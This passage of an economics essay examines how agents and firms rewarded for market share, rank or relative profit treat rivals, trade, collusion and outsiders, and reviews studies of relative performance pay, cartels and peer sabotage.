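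Cutting off something a rival needs is a more direct way to shrink it. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-42/21 P* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €20 million on Lithuania's national railway company, which had dismantled 19 kilometres of track, according to White & Case's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the essential facilities doctrine*. A firm that only refuses to share something it built for its own use faces less legal risk. The European Commission treats such a refusal as abusive only if rivals can't compete without the thing and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the firm that asked for it. An agent could therefore hurt its rivals a good deal without breaking this rule.

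An agent can also raise its share by buying rivals. If a shop with 40 of the market's 100 units buys a competitor with 20, its share rises to 60 per cent. If it then closes the competitor and the competitor's customers give up cycling, its share is 50 per cent, still up from 40. A share agent might pay far more for this than a profit-maximiser would, as it might to keep a newcomer out.

New rivals also threaten an agent's share, and it might shut them out by writing the market's rules. For example, an online marketplace that also sells its own goods could reject new sellers at its discretion. The European Commission lists a similar arrangement, in which a dominant firm both regulates a market and competes in it, among practices that may be inherently harmful.

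The easiest method is to change what counts as the market. An agent could narrow the market, as with the vending machines, or change the unit of measurement. A shop that sells 300 children's bicycles at $100 each, while its rivals sell 100 racing bicycles at $700 each, has 75 per cent of the market by number and 30 per cent by value. Choosing the higher figure is as harmless to the rivals as narrowing the market.

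### When a profit-maximiser does the same

Profit-maximising firms sometimes attack rivals too, but only when they expect to profit from it. In predatory pricing, a firm sells below cost to drive out competitors, hoping to charge more once they have gone. Suppose a price war costs a shop $5,000 a month for six months, after which its only rival closes and the shop earns $8,000 a month more than before the war. It recovers the $30,000 it lost in just under four months. If the rival has only an even chance of closing, the average gain is $4,000 a month and recovery takes seven and a half months. A profit-maximising agent would not start the war if it expected a new shop to open within that time.

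Attacking one rival can also benefit a firm by deterring others. A chain with shops in twenty towns might accept a loss in one to discourage newcomers in the other nineteen. In later work, Salop and Scheffman mention research on predators that want a reputation as tough competitors, and a model in which Standard Oil's alleged price-cutting made sense as a way to buy its rivals cheaply.

An agent rewarded for market share doesn't need to recover its losses, so laws designed for profit-seekers might not cover it. *Predatory Pricing*, a proposal for how American courts should judge predation cases, would require proof both that the predator priced below cost and that it was likely to recoup its losses. An agent that never meant to raise its prices again might drive out its rivals and escape liability under that test.

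The European rules would catch it more easily, because the European Commission considers recoupment irrelevant to whether a dominant firm's conduct is an abuse. It compares the firm's prices with its costs. Prices below average variable cost are predatory, where variable costs are those that rise with each extra sale. Prices between that and average total cost are predatory only if they are part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition, and prices above average total cost are not predatory.

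Economists disagree about how often predation pays. Salop and Scheffman point out that a large firm in a price war loses money faster than its smaller victim, in exchange for later profits that may never come. They think raising rivals' costs is a more credible threat because it can be profitable immediately. The Cato Institute's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* argues that theories of this kind are no more valid than the theory of predatory pricing, which it calls widely discarded. If the sceptics are right, a profit-maximising agent would seldom have reason to attack its rivals. But their argument depends on predation being unprofitable, so it gives no reassurance about an agent that maximises market share.

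### Ranked tournaments

Scoring by rank creates a similar incentive, which the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. His main example is a tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each does better in any single round by refusing, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. People submit strategies, every strategy plays every other, and the organisers usually reward those with the highest total scores.

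Oesterheld considers a variant in which players occasionally get the chance to remove 100 points from their opponent's score, without losing any points themselves and without the opponent being able to detect it. A player rewarded for its own points has no reason to do this. A player rewarded for its rank always does, because the opponent might drop below it in the final standings. It would even give up a few of its own points for the chance. A player can behave this way without valuing the opponent's loss for its own sake.

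The incentive to harm rivals is strongest with two entrants, since one can rise only if the other falls. With 40 entrants, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be the one whose score matters. An entrant that sacrifices some of its own score to harm one opponent also helps all the others, who sacrifice nothing. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their matches are effectively zero-sum however many others take part. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, and larger in more complex games.

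Market share follows the same pattern when the firms are the same size. With two equal firms, each will give up to one of its own units to destroy one of the other's. With five firms, each will give up to a quarter of a unit, and with 40, about a fortieth. But a firm with 80 per cent of the market will give up to four units to destroy one of a rival's, whether the other 20 per cent belongs to one rival or fifty. Extra rivals may also offer little protection against an attack that hits them all at once, such as a costly regulation. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment in which sabotage reduced every opponent's output, and the number of contestants did not affect how much players sabotaged.

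An agent that wants to rank first gains nothing from hurting the runner-up any further once it is certain to win. In Spanish football, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, sendings-off were generally less likely when the gap in goals was wider. An agent that wants market share, by contrast, becomes more willing to make sacrifices to shrink its rivals as its lead grows. Contestants for a single prize also usually sabotage their ablest rival, whereas a share agent would attack whichever firm was cheapest to damage, which could well be the smallest, because every unit of rivals' sales counts equally against its share.

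Ranking also encourages gambling when only the top places earn a reward. In Oesterheld's example, a player who could reliably score 90 and finish between tenth and twentieth might prefer a 10 per cent chance of scoring 100 and coming first, even though it would otherwise score nothing and come last. The temptation is greatest for a contestant on its last chance. Suppose an agent is $3,000 behind in the final month of a contest that only the leader wins, and its rival's total won't change. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of making $5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $10,000 loses $8,500 on average, but the agent would still take it because it would otherwise have no chance of winning.

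### Ranking agents against those they never play

To prevent sabotage, Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant's strategy plays only against strategies in the other group, and the organisers rank it only against those in its own. A strategy then can't improve its rank by taking points from an opponent, because it is never ranked against the strategies it plays. The split doesn't remove the incentive to gamble, since the reward still goes to the top places.

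Splitting the entrants makes the results less reliable because each strategy faces fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, a strategy would normally face 39. Oesterheld says splitting reduces this to 19, though two equal groups would give each strategy 20. Having fewer opponents matters less in large tournaments, but the incentive to sabotage is usually weaker there too.

The remedy can also fail if outsiders ignore it. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce an overall winner, which will give entrants who care about that prestige a reason to sabotage again. Publishing just the scores would still let people compare the two groups. The organisers could release only the rankings, but a close second would then look the same as a distant one and bring less credit, which might encourage entrants to gamble more.

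The bicycle shop's owner could use the same idea by comparing the shop's profit with that of similar shops in distant towns. Damaging the competitor across the street would then improve the agent's rank only if it raised the shop's own profit, so the agent would have no more reason to sabotage it than a profit-maximiser would. However, the comparison shops would have to be beyond the agent's reach, and a capable agent might find a way to harm them through a shared wholesaler. This fix doesn't work for market share, which always compares a firm with the rivals it competes against.

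## How do the two objectives treat trade, price competition and collusion?

An agent that maximises its share of resources may also refuse deals that would make both sides richer. Suppose an agent and its only rival have 50 units of resources each, and sharing a warehouse would bring the agent 10 more units and the rival 30 more. The agent would accept if it were maximising profit, because it would gain 10 units, but refuse if it were maximising share, because its share would fall from 50 per cent to 60/140, or 42.9 per cent.

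### Which deals a share agent accepts

As with the cycling festival, the agent's share rises only if it grows by a larger percentage than its rival. If a deal brings the agent a units and the rival b units, a/x must be greater than b/R, which is the same as:

a/b > x/R

The agent will accept a deal only if its share of the joint gain is larger than its current market share. With half the market, it needs more than 20 of the 40 units that the warehouse would bring. With 80 per cent it needs more than 32, and with 95 per cent more than 38. If every division of the joint gain were equally likely, an agent with a 20 per cent market share would refuse 20 per cent of such deals, and one with a 95 per cent share would refuse 95 per cent.

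An agent maximising its profit lead would refuse half of these trades whatever its size, because it accepts only when it gains more than its rival. A small agent that maximises its share is therefore easier to trade with. Suppose such an agent had 20 units and its rival 80, and the warehouse would bring the agent 10 more and the rival 30 more. The agent's share would rise from 20 to 21.4 per cent, even though it would fall another 20 units behind.

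The agent may accept a trade it first refused if the two sides can divide the gain differently. If the rival hands over 12 of its 30 units, the agent has 72 units out of 140, a share of 51.4 per cent, and a profit-maximising rival is still 18 units better off. But if both sides maximise share and nobody else is in the market, no division can raise both shares, because they always add up to 100 per cent. Splitting the gain in proportion to their present sizes would avoid a loss of share for either side, but it would leave both shares unchanged and give neither a reason to trade.

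A third firm makes such deals possible again. If three firms have 50 units each and two of them make a deal that brings each of them 10 more units, their shares rise from 33.3 to 35.3 per cent, while the third firm's share falls to 29.4 per cent.

The rule applies only to people whose resources count in the denominator. An agent that maximises its share of the bicycle market has no objection to enriching its bank or its tyre supplier. But for an agent that maximises its share of the world's wealth, every trading partner is a rival. It would accept nearly any profitable deal while it was small and become harder to strike a deal with as it grew.

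### When rivalry helps customers

Customers can benefit when firms refuse to let each other prosper. In the Cournot duopoly, the standard model of competition between two firms, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the market price then adjusts until buyers take everything. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and the price in dollars is 12 − Q, where Q is the two firms' combined sales.

If the firms sell q₁ and q₂ units, the first earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). That profit is highest when 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0. The firms are identical, so each sells the same amount, 4 units. The price is $4 and each firm earns $16.

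If each firm instead maximises its profit lead over the other, the first firm's lead is (12 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂), which is highest when 12 − 2q₁ = 0. This condition doesn't depend on q₂, so the firm sells 6 units whatever its rival does. If the rival is still selling 4, the price falls to $2. The first firm's profit drops from $16 to $12, but its rival's drops from $16 to $8, so the first firm gains a $4 lead. The rival has the same incentive, so both sell 6, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything.

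If the firms formed a cartel and agreed to restrict their sales, they would maximise their joint profit, Q(12 − Q), by selling 6 units in total, or 3 each. The price would be $6, and each firm would make a profit of $18.

The most eager buyer values the product at almost $12, and each further unit is worth a dollar less. Buyers' total gain after paying the price is therefore the area of a triangle, Q²/2. Total surplus is this gain plus the firms' profits.

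| What the firms maximise | Each sells | Price | Profit each | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 4 | $4 | $16 | $32 | $64 |
| Profit lead | 6 | $0 | $0 | $72 | $72 |
| Joint profit, as a cartel | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 | $54 |

Capping the score makes no difference here. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, analyse a company that owns two plants and offers a fixed bonus to whichever manager earns the higher profit. A manager can't win more than the bonus, so the objective is bounded, yet both managers produce as much as they would if each were maximising their profit lead over the other. In the paper's example, a manager who sells 6 units can't be beaten. If the other sells more than 6, the price drops below cost and the larger seller loses more money. If the other sells less than 6, the price stays above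 cost and the smaller seller earns less. When both sell 6, the price equals cost, so the company makes no profit even though it offered the bonus to raise profits. Amir and colleagues call this result Schaffer's paradox, after the economist Mark Schaffer.

The effect is smaller when the products differ. If a unit sold by one firm lowers the other's price by only 50 cents, profit-maximisers earn about $23 each and bonus-seekers $18. If neither firm's sales affect the other's price, the two objectives lead to the same behaviour.

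### A share agent with money to lose

The profit-lead agents stop at 6 units each, but an agent that maximises share has no such limit in the model. Selling more always raises its share, q₁/(q₁+q₂), as long as its rival sells anything. Once combined sales pass 12, the formula gives a negative price, which means the firms are paying people to take the product. A more realistic version adds $30 to both the price and the cost of each unit, making the price 42 − Q. Profits stay the same at every level of sales, but a firm that would have charged a negative price now sells below cost instead.

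Suppose each share agent can afford to lose $80. Each will sell 10 units at $22, losing $8 on every one. If each can afford to lose $560, each will sell 20 units at $2, losing $28 on every one. Each agent has a 50 per cent share in both cases, so the extra $960 in combined losses changes neither score. Buyers gain from the lower price, but total surplus falls from $40 with the smaller budgets, already below the cartel's $54, to minus $320 with the larger ones, because the firms spend $30 on every unit, including some that buyers value at barely $2.

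Budget size also determines who wins. Both firms lose the same amount per unit, so their sales are proportional to their budgets, and an agent with three-quarters of the combined money gets three-quarters of the market. Every extra dollar, whether borrowed or earned in an unrelated business, buys more share. This gives an agent that maximises market share a strong reason to seek resources, which neither profit objective does in this model. Profit-maximisers sell 4 units each and profit-lead maximisers sell 6 each, however much money they have.

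The owner could remove most of the problem by telling the agent to win as much share as it can without selling at a loss. If both owners did this, combined sales would stop at 12 units, with the price equal to cost and total surplus at its maximum of $72. Sales would stop there because the objective takes account of money, as it did for the agents that treated spending as a loss, and not because market share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

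### Who gains from a cartel

Two profit-maximisers have a reason to form a cartel, since each earns $18 a month instead of $16. Each also has a reason to cheat, because if one keeps to 3 units, the other can earn $20.25 that month by selling 4.5. But if the cheated firm then competes normally in every later month, the cheat gains $2.25 once and loses $2 a month from then on. The cartel can last if both firms value a dollar next month at about 53 cents or more today, since (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) ≈ 0.53.

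The cartel does nothing for two firms that each maximise their profit lead, because one firm's lead is the other's deficit and no agreement can raise both. At the cartel price each has a lead of zero, as it did when the price was zero. Either firm could break the agreement by selling 6 units, which would leave its own profit at $18 and cut its rival's to $9, giving it a lead of $9. The threat of a price war wouldn't deter it, because a price war would only return its lead to zero.

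Many firms presumably care about both their own profit and their rivals'. If two firms each score themselves on their own profit minus half the other's, a cartel between them lasts only if they value next month's score at least 61 per cent as much as this month's. The threshold is 53 per cent for firms that maximise only their own profit, and it approaches 100 per cent as the weight on the rival's profit approaches one. Matsumura and Matsushima found in 2012 that relative motives weaken cartels in this way.

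*Collusive Stability with Relative Performance and Network Externalities* (2024) qualifies the result. A relative motive makes cheating on a cartel more attractive, because cheating hurts the rival, but it also makes the price war that follows harsher. With ordinary products, the temptation to cheat has the larger effect. With products that become much more valuable as more people use them, such as a messaging service, the harsher price war can matter more. A stronger relative motive can then make the cartel more stable, unless the firms care only about their lead over the rival.

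Two agents that care only about market share can't both gain from a cartel either, but they could if each cared even slightly about money. An agreement to keep their shares at 50 per cent would save both of them the cost of fighting over share, though each would have to trust the other not to take advantage.

The economist Carl Lundgren patented a method of preventing collusion by rewarding relative profit. Lundgren (2006), in *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion*, proposes paying each manager according to the firm's profit minus a weighted average of its rivals' profits. He concedes that this gives managers a direct reason to sabotage other firms. He expects the law to deter them, and also suggests cancelling any pay they would gain from sabotage at a rival, even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

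### Three firms

With three firms, if each firm's score is its own profit minus the average of the other two firms' profits, the scores still add up to zero, so an agreement among all three can't benefit them all. But as Satoh and Tanaka (2014) point out in *Relative profit maximization in asymmetric oligopoly*, one firm's gain is no longer a single rival's loss. This leaves room for two firms to collude against the third.

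Lundgren argues that such a pair has a reason to collude only if the firms' costs differ, and the example supports this. Three identical firms with no costs sell 4 units each at a price of zero. If two of them jointly cut their sales, the price rises, but the third firm still sells 4 and earns more than either. If the third firm instead has a cost of $3 a unit, the price without collusion is $1, and that firm sells at a loss because its sales hold down the other firms' profits. If the two lower-cost firms then collude, the price rises to $2 and their combined score rises from 9 to 10, while the third firm's falls from −9 to −10. Buyers pay twice as much, though still less than the $3.75 that three competing profit-maximisers with these costs would charge.

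Three identical profit-maximising firms without costs earn $9 each if they compete and $12 each if they all collude. If only two collude, they restrict their sales while the third expands, and the two earn only $8 each. In this model, profit-maximisers therefore gain from collusion only if the whole industry joins, whereas agents that maximise relative profit can benefit only from agreements that leave somebody out.

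### Which firms survive

An owner may ask for profit but get an agent that pursues relative success, if relative success determines which agents stay in business. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that firms behave as if they maximise profit because those that don't will fail. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this isn't generally true when firms have market power, meaning that their decisions affect the market price. Such a firm can give up a little profit and reduce the profits of its profit-maximising competitors by more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than they are. For example, the firm that raised its sales from 4 units to 6 gave up some profit but earned $12 to its rival's $8.

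*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) models firms that tend to copy whatever has been most successful and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they all act as if they couldn't influence the price, and increase output until the price equals their marginal cost. This result doesn't require any firm to want its rivals to fail.

In the duopoly, for example, each firm starts by selling 4 units and earning $16. One firm tries selling 5 and earns $15, while the second earns $12. The second firm copies the first, which earned more, and both then earn $10. One then tries 6 and earns $6 to the other's $5. The other copies it again, and both profits fall to zero. A firm that then moves to 7 units loses $7 while the other loses $6, and a firm that moves back to 5 earns $5 while the other earns $6, so neither move is copied.

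Owners could also select for relative success in agents they had told to maximise profit. This would happen if each owner regularly replaced its agent with a copy of whichever agent in the market had earned the most.

It is less clear how reliably imitation has this effect. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that the prediction fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. The firms would then spend some of the time at every output level that they could all choose together. Yet in their experiments, the original prediction still described market outcomes well. In an experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, players were drawn to imitation at first but learned to behave differently. Imitation may therefore better predict how agents behave in a new market than in a familiar one.

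A relative motive can also increase a firm's own profit if its rivals adapt to it. Suppose one firm maximises its profit lead over a rival that maximises profit. The first sells 6 units, the second does best by selling 3, and they earn $18 and $9. The first firm earns $2 more than it would if both maximised profit. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, prove that players who care about both their own and their relative results earn more than pure profit-maximisers in a wide range of games, including many models of competition between firms.

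This tempts owners who care only about money. If each owner can choose how heavily its agent weighs the rival's profit, and each agent knows the other's objective, both owners in the example will choose a weight of one third. The agents then sell 4.5 units each at $3 and earn $13.50, which is less than they would earn if both owners had asked for plain profit. An owner whose rival's agent cares only about the profit lead earns more by asking for plain profit, because it then makes $9 instead of nothing.

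However, an agent can sometimes survive without eliminating its competitors. *Unbeatable Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and Potapova, 2021) discusses financial models in which an investment strategy survives if its share of the market's wealth stays above some positive level indefinitely, whatever strategies the other investors use. This standard is relative, but several investors can meet it at once. Selection by survival favours the most aggressive agents only where survival depends on doing better than the others.

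### Entry, research and quality

The duopoly model, in which prices are low, assumes that both firms stay in business. Satoh and Tanaka (2015), in *Free entry oligopoly, Cournot, Bertrand and relative profit maximization*, let firms decide whether to enter a market in which each must pay a fixed cost. They find that maximising relative profit leads to lower prices but fewer and larger firms. Suppose the fixed cost is $4, the highest price anyone would pay is $11 above the cost of making a unit, and each unit a firm sells lowers its rivals' prices by 75 cents. The market then has room for five profit-maximising firms, charging $2.20 above unit cost, but only three that maximise relative profit, charging $1 above unit cost.

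With identical products the result can reverse. If each firm in the earlier market, where the price is 12 − Q, also has a fixed cost of $1, profit-maximisers keep entering until there are eleven of them and the price is $1. With profit-lead maximisers, a second firm would push the price to zero and couldn't recover its fixed cost, so an owner who foresaw this wouldn't open one. The first firm would then have no rival to compare itself with and would charge the monopoly price of $6.

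*From walrasian oligopolies to natural monopoly* (Alós Ferrer, Ania Martínez and Vega-Redondo, 1997) finds that when imitating firms can enter and leave a market, production technology determines the market's structure, and a single firm may end up supplying everyone (a natural monopoly).

Relative motives also affect spending on research. Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2009), in *Relative Performance and R&D Competition*, model two firms that first invest in lowering their costs and then compete. Each firm maximises its own profit minus some fraction of its rival's. Research spending falls slightly as that fraction rises from zero to one third, then increases. At a given level of costs, the benefit of a further dollar of research is about 1.6 per cent lower when the fraction is one third than when it is zero, and 12.5 per cent higher than at zero as the fraction approaches one.

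With three or more firms, the later increase disappears and a stronger relative motive only reduces research, as long as no firm gives its rivals' average profit more weight than its own. Joint research suffers even with two firms, because competition passes most of the savings to customers and neither firm gets ahead of the other. The value of joint research to the firms approaches zero as the relative motive approaches full strength. Matsumura and colleagues also find that when two firms with any positive relative motive do research separately, they invest less than would be best for society.

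Moghadam (2015), in *Price and Non-Price Competition in Oligopoly*, shows that maximising relative profit doesn't always make competition tougher when firms choose both price and quality. Such firms compete hardest on whatever takes most from their rivals. If customers switch readily for a lower price but hardly notice quality, the firms may set both lower than profit-maximisers would. If quality attracts more of a rival's customers than price does, they may offer better quality at a higher price. When quality is a fixed cost and the products are substitutes, Moghadam finds no case in which relative motives lead to both higher prices and lower quality.

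### People outside the market

Neither objective includes harm to anyone else. Suppose each unit sold in the duopoly causes $6 of pollution damage to people who live nearby. After subtracting the damage, the total benefit is $16 with profit-maximisers, $0 with profit-lead maximisers and $18 with a cartel. The cartel now produces the highest total benefit, but only because it sells the fewest units. An agent with either objective has no reason to consider the damage unless a tax, a lawsuit or its other values give it one.

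Extra output can also be wasteful without pollution. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega Redondo's result to shared resources such as fisheries. Suppose two companies send boats to the same lake, and each boat earns 12 − Q dollars more than it could elsewhere, where Q is now the total number of boats. Profit-maximisers send 4 boats each and gain $32 between them. Companies that maximise their lead, or that keep copying the more successful one, send 6 each and gain nothing. The calculation is the same as before, but customers don't benefit from the extra fishing if the fish are sold in a large market whose price doesn't change.

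The same happens when firms compete by spending on something other than the product. The two agents that each spent $25,000 to win part of a $100,000 market would each spend $50,000 if they maximised their profit lead, so together they would spend the market's entire value.

Relative objectives do protect outsiders from some joint lobbying. Lundgren points out that firms in an industry can legally lobby together for laws that raise all their profits at the public's expense. For example, two profit-maximisers would both want a subsidy that paid each of them $5 a month. If each firm instead maximised its profit lead over the other, neither would have a reason to ask for the subsidy, because it wouldn't change either firm's lead. Each would still lobby for rules that favoured it over the other.

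But an agent that maximises its profit lead has no reason to avoid a disaster that hits its rival equally. Lundgren notes that managers paid for relative performance have an incentive to copy one another's strategies, and that an industry of such firms could take very large risks if they all took the same ones. If two electric bicycle shops buy the same cheap, untested batteries and a recall costs each $50,000, the difference between their profits stays the same. A profit-maximising agent would take its own $50,000 loss into account.

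## What have relative rewards done to the conduct of companies?

Many boards tie part of their top managers' pay to how the company performs against a group of peers, in profit, share price or some other measure. This practice, called relative performance evaluation, provides evidence on how people behave when their income depends on beating other firms.

Boards tie pay to relative performance mainly to remove the effect of luck. An article in Strategic Finance gives the example of airlines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every airline's results collapsed, so profit alone was a poor guide to how well each was managed, and comparing airlines was more useful. Likewise, in a good year, a company that grows by 7 per cent may have done badly if its peers grew by 15 per cent.

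The practice has spread from about 20 per cent of companies in 2006 to 65 per cent, according to the same article. A chief executive with such a contract can earn, on average, up to 75 per cent of the previous year's total pay, or roughly $7 million, by outperforming the peers.

Most performance goals are still absolute. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) analysed more than 350,000 executive contracts at listed American companies and found about 650,000 absolute goals and 77,000 relative ones between 2006 and 2021. Many of the relative goals also had little to do with direct competitors. In 2021, about 40 per cent of the firms with relative contracts compared themselves only with a stock-market index such as the S&P 500.

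Relative and absolute goals both usually come with a ceiling on pay. The manager gets nothing below a threshold, more as performance improves, and no further increase once performance reaches a stated maximum. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of measuring managers against rivals, but not the effect of a ceiling.

### Relative pay inside cartels

Economists have long wondered why boards don't use relative pay more, given how much luck it removes from pay. Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, tested whether boards avoid it because they fear sabotage. Sabotage here mostly means setting very low prices, producing too much or advertising heavily, which hurts rivals' profits more than the firm's own.

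Illegal cartels provided a test of this because managers of their member firms had little freedom to sabotage rivals. Cartel members have agreed on prices or output, or have divided up the market, so it is harder for them to start a price war. If fear of sabotage normally deters boards from using relative pay, cartel members should use it more than other firms.

One study matched pay records with cartels that American and European authorities had convicted. The sample covers 2,026 firms from 1998 to 2014, with 22,276 observations, each of one firm in one year. Of these firms, 106 belonged to a cartel at some point, giving 708 observations of cartel members. In about 7 per cent of all observations, the chief executive had a goal that depended purely on results relative to a chosen peer group.

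Cartel membership raised that figure by 4.7 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on what else the analysis held constant, which made relative pay about 1.7 to 2 times as likely. The increase was 11.7 points in industries where a few firms dominate, and close to zero elsewhere. This fits the sabotage explanation, because one firm can do more damage to another when there are only a few firms. Cartel membership made no clear difference to the use of broad indices, which no single firm can do much to lower.

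Cartel members also chose peers more like themselves, and were disproportionately likely to choose other members of the same cartel. Two firms that care only about their lead over each other can't both gain from a cartel, but these managers had other goals too, and breaking a cartel agreement can be costly.

When the authorities broke up a cartel, its members often stopped using relative pay. In a 2019 draft of the study, 9.0 per cent of firms dropped it in the year their cartel ended, compared with 1.8 per cent in an ordinary year. The difference is large, given that only about one cartel member in eight used relative pay. But cartel endings make up only about 0.5 per cent of the sample, so the result depends on roughly ten firms.

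Relative pay might instead have caused the cartels, by making competition so fierce that firms wanted a truce. Bloomfield and colleagues checked which came first. Belonging to a cartel was associated with a 4.5-point increase in the use of relative pay a year later, but only a 1.8-point increase a year earlier, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a summary for a general audience, they conclude that the data reject the idea that relative pay leads to cartels. That conclusion is too strong. Each estimate has a standard error of about two points, so the true figures could easily be equal.

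Members' share prices did not track those of their peers more closely during the cartel, as they should have if cartels made relative pay more useful by exposing members to the same shocks. The change also did not coincide with a general overhaul of executive pay, and firms that kept the same chief executive also dropped relative pay more often when their cartels ended.

The sample includes only cartels that the authorities caught, and the data can't correct for this. If relative pay makes a cartel easier to catch, perhaps because its members are more eager to cheat on each other, relative pay would be more common in caught cartels than in hidden ones, even if belonging to a cartel had no effect on pay.

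The study also looked for signs of sabotage. Outside cartels, firms that paid managers for performance relative to chosen peers had about 5 per cent higher sales for their size, slightly more than 5 per cent higher costs, and about 22 per cent more advertising. These differences did not appear among firms that used broad indices or among cartel members, though the advertising comparison for cartel members has only 176 observations and could miss a moderate effect.

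Fear of sabotage is therefore a plausible reason for boards to avoid relative pay, and better supported than the alternatives that Bloomfield and colleagues tested. There may be other reasons too. Managers can protect themselves against market-wide shocks through their own investments, and powerful managers may write contracts that suit them. A board could also behave as the study predicts without understanding the theory, or even knowing about the cartel, by trying relative pay and dropping it if profits fell.

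### How companies treat the peers they are measured against

*Relative performance evaluation and strategic peer-harming disclosures* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, 2024) examines firms that pay their chief executives based on how the firm's shares perform relative to those of peers specified in their contracts. These firms routinely published information that lowered their peers' share prices, sometimes naming them. They seemed to target the peers whose losses would most benefit their own chief executives.

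The affected share prices did not recover. If the information had been false, investors would probably have found out and the prices would have risen again, so it was probably true. The firms may have meant to harm their peers, but investors ended up better informed. A ban on false statements would not cover this kind of sabotage, so it would be hard to forbid.

Firms that pay managers for relative performance also seem to withhold information that could help competitors. *Disclosure Costs of Relative Performance Evaluation* finds that these firms publish fewer voluntary forecasts and redact more of their mandatory filings. The reasoning is that a competitor could use the information to invest more wisely, which would reduce the manager's expected pay.

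Hiring gives firms another way to harm their peers. Suppose an engineer earns her employer $300,000 a year more than it pays her, and a competitor hires her away for $50,000 a year more than she is worth to it. The competitor loses $50,000 a year and her old employer loses $300,000, so the competitor comes out $250,000 ahead relative to its rival. A manager paid only for absolute profit would not make the offer. The tactic works only if the engineer is hard to replace.

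Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues (2025), in *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition*, looked for this pattern in employees' career records from 2009 to 2019, covering 1,113 firms and 4,359 rivals. A firm was 3.1 percentage points more likely to hire from a given rival in years when that rival was in its peer group, an increase of about a fifth. The number of people it hired from the rival rose by about 7.4 per cent. The effect was strongest for skilled and long-serving employees, and for firms where relative performance mattered more to the chief executive's pay.

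Similar firms need similar staff, which might explain the result without any wish to do harm, but then the peer should also have hired more from the firm, and it did not. Nor did firms hire more from the separate list of companies they use to decide how much to pay their executives. These checks make a coincidence less likely, although Bloomfield and colleagues accept that intent is hard to establish. A firm may also have wanted the employees for good reasons and seen the damage to its peer as a bonus.

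Relative pay may affect a firm's conduct more when its peers have it too. Feichter, Moers and Timmermans (2022), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness*, compared firms whose peers also used them as a benchmark with firms whose peers did not. They searched headlines from about 19,000 news sources and social media sites for competitive moves, such as price cuts, new products, lawsuits and mergers. The average firm made about 33 moves a year. Firms with the most mutual comparisons made about 36 per cent more moves than those with none, spent more on advertising and had lower profit margins.

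*The Effect of Peer Group Overlap in Executives' RPE Contracts*, an early version of that study, covers 181 firms and finds that relative pay made little difference to competitive moves when comparisons were not mutual. The hiring study suggests that one-sided comparisons can still cause harm, since most peer relationships in it were one-sided. Both results can hold if companies often harm peers in ways the news seldom reports, such as hiring their best engineers.

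### When managers aim for market share

None of these studies concerns market share itself. Armstrong and Collopy (1996) come closer in *Competitor Orientation*. They asked 1,016 people, mostly business students with work experience, to make decisions for a fictional company. In the basic version, a low price would bring $40 million in profit over five years and a high price $80 million. Some subjects saw only these figures, and others also saw what would happen to a competitor.

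In the "harm" version, the competitor would lose $100 million if the subject chose the low price and earn $40 million if the subject chose the high one. In the "beat" version, it would earn $20 million at the low price and $160 million at the high one. In both versions, a subject who chose the low price gave up $40 million to cost the competitor $140 million. In later versions, subjects judged two managers who had already made these choices, so that they couldn't justify the low price by hoping for future profits. The table gives the percentage who preferred the less profitable option.

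| Decision | No competitor shown | Harm version | Beat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a price, profits over 5 years | 14 | 34 | 60 |
| Set a price, profits over 20 years | 12 | 45 | 30 |
| Judge past managers, 5 years | not tested | 40 | 51 |
| Judge past managers, 20 years | not tested | 25 | 30 |
| Judge past managers of equally valuable divisions | not tested | 52 | 34 |

A wish to finish ahead could explain choosing the low price in the beat version, but not in the harm version, where the high price also wins. Yet a third or more of the subjects who set prices in that version chose the low one. One wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." The percentages vary a good deal, and Armstrong and Collopy couldn't explain why the beat result halved when the period was longer.

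These subjects had seen the competitor's profits, but nobody had told them to win market share or beat anyone. The same thing happened in an older experiment that Armstrong and Collopy describe, in which pairs of players each chose black or red. If both chose black, each earned 8 points, and if both chose red, each earned 5. If the choices differed, red earned 2 and black earned 1, so only red could put a player ahead. The experimenters asked players to earn as much as they could and paid them for their points. About a third of those who saw only their own earnings chose red. Among those who also saw the other player's earnings, red made up almost 90 per cent of the last 20 choices. Some players may have chosen red out of caution, because it earned more than black if the other player chose red.

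In experiments by Morton Deutsch, which Armstrong and Collopy also cite, telling people to do better than their opponents left both sides worse off than telling them to do as well as they could for themselves.

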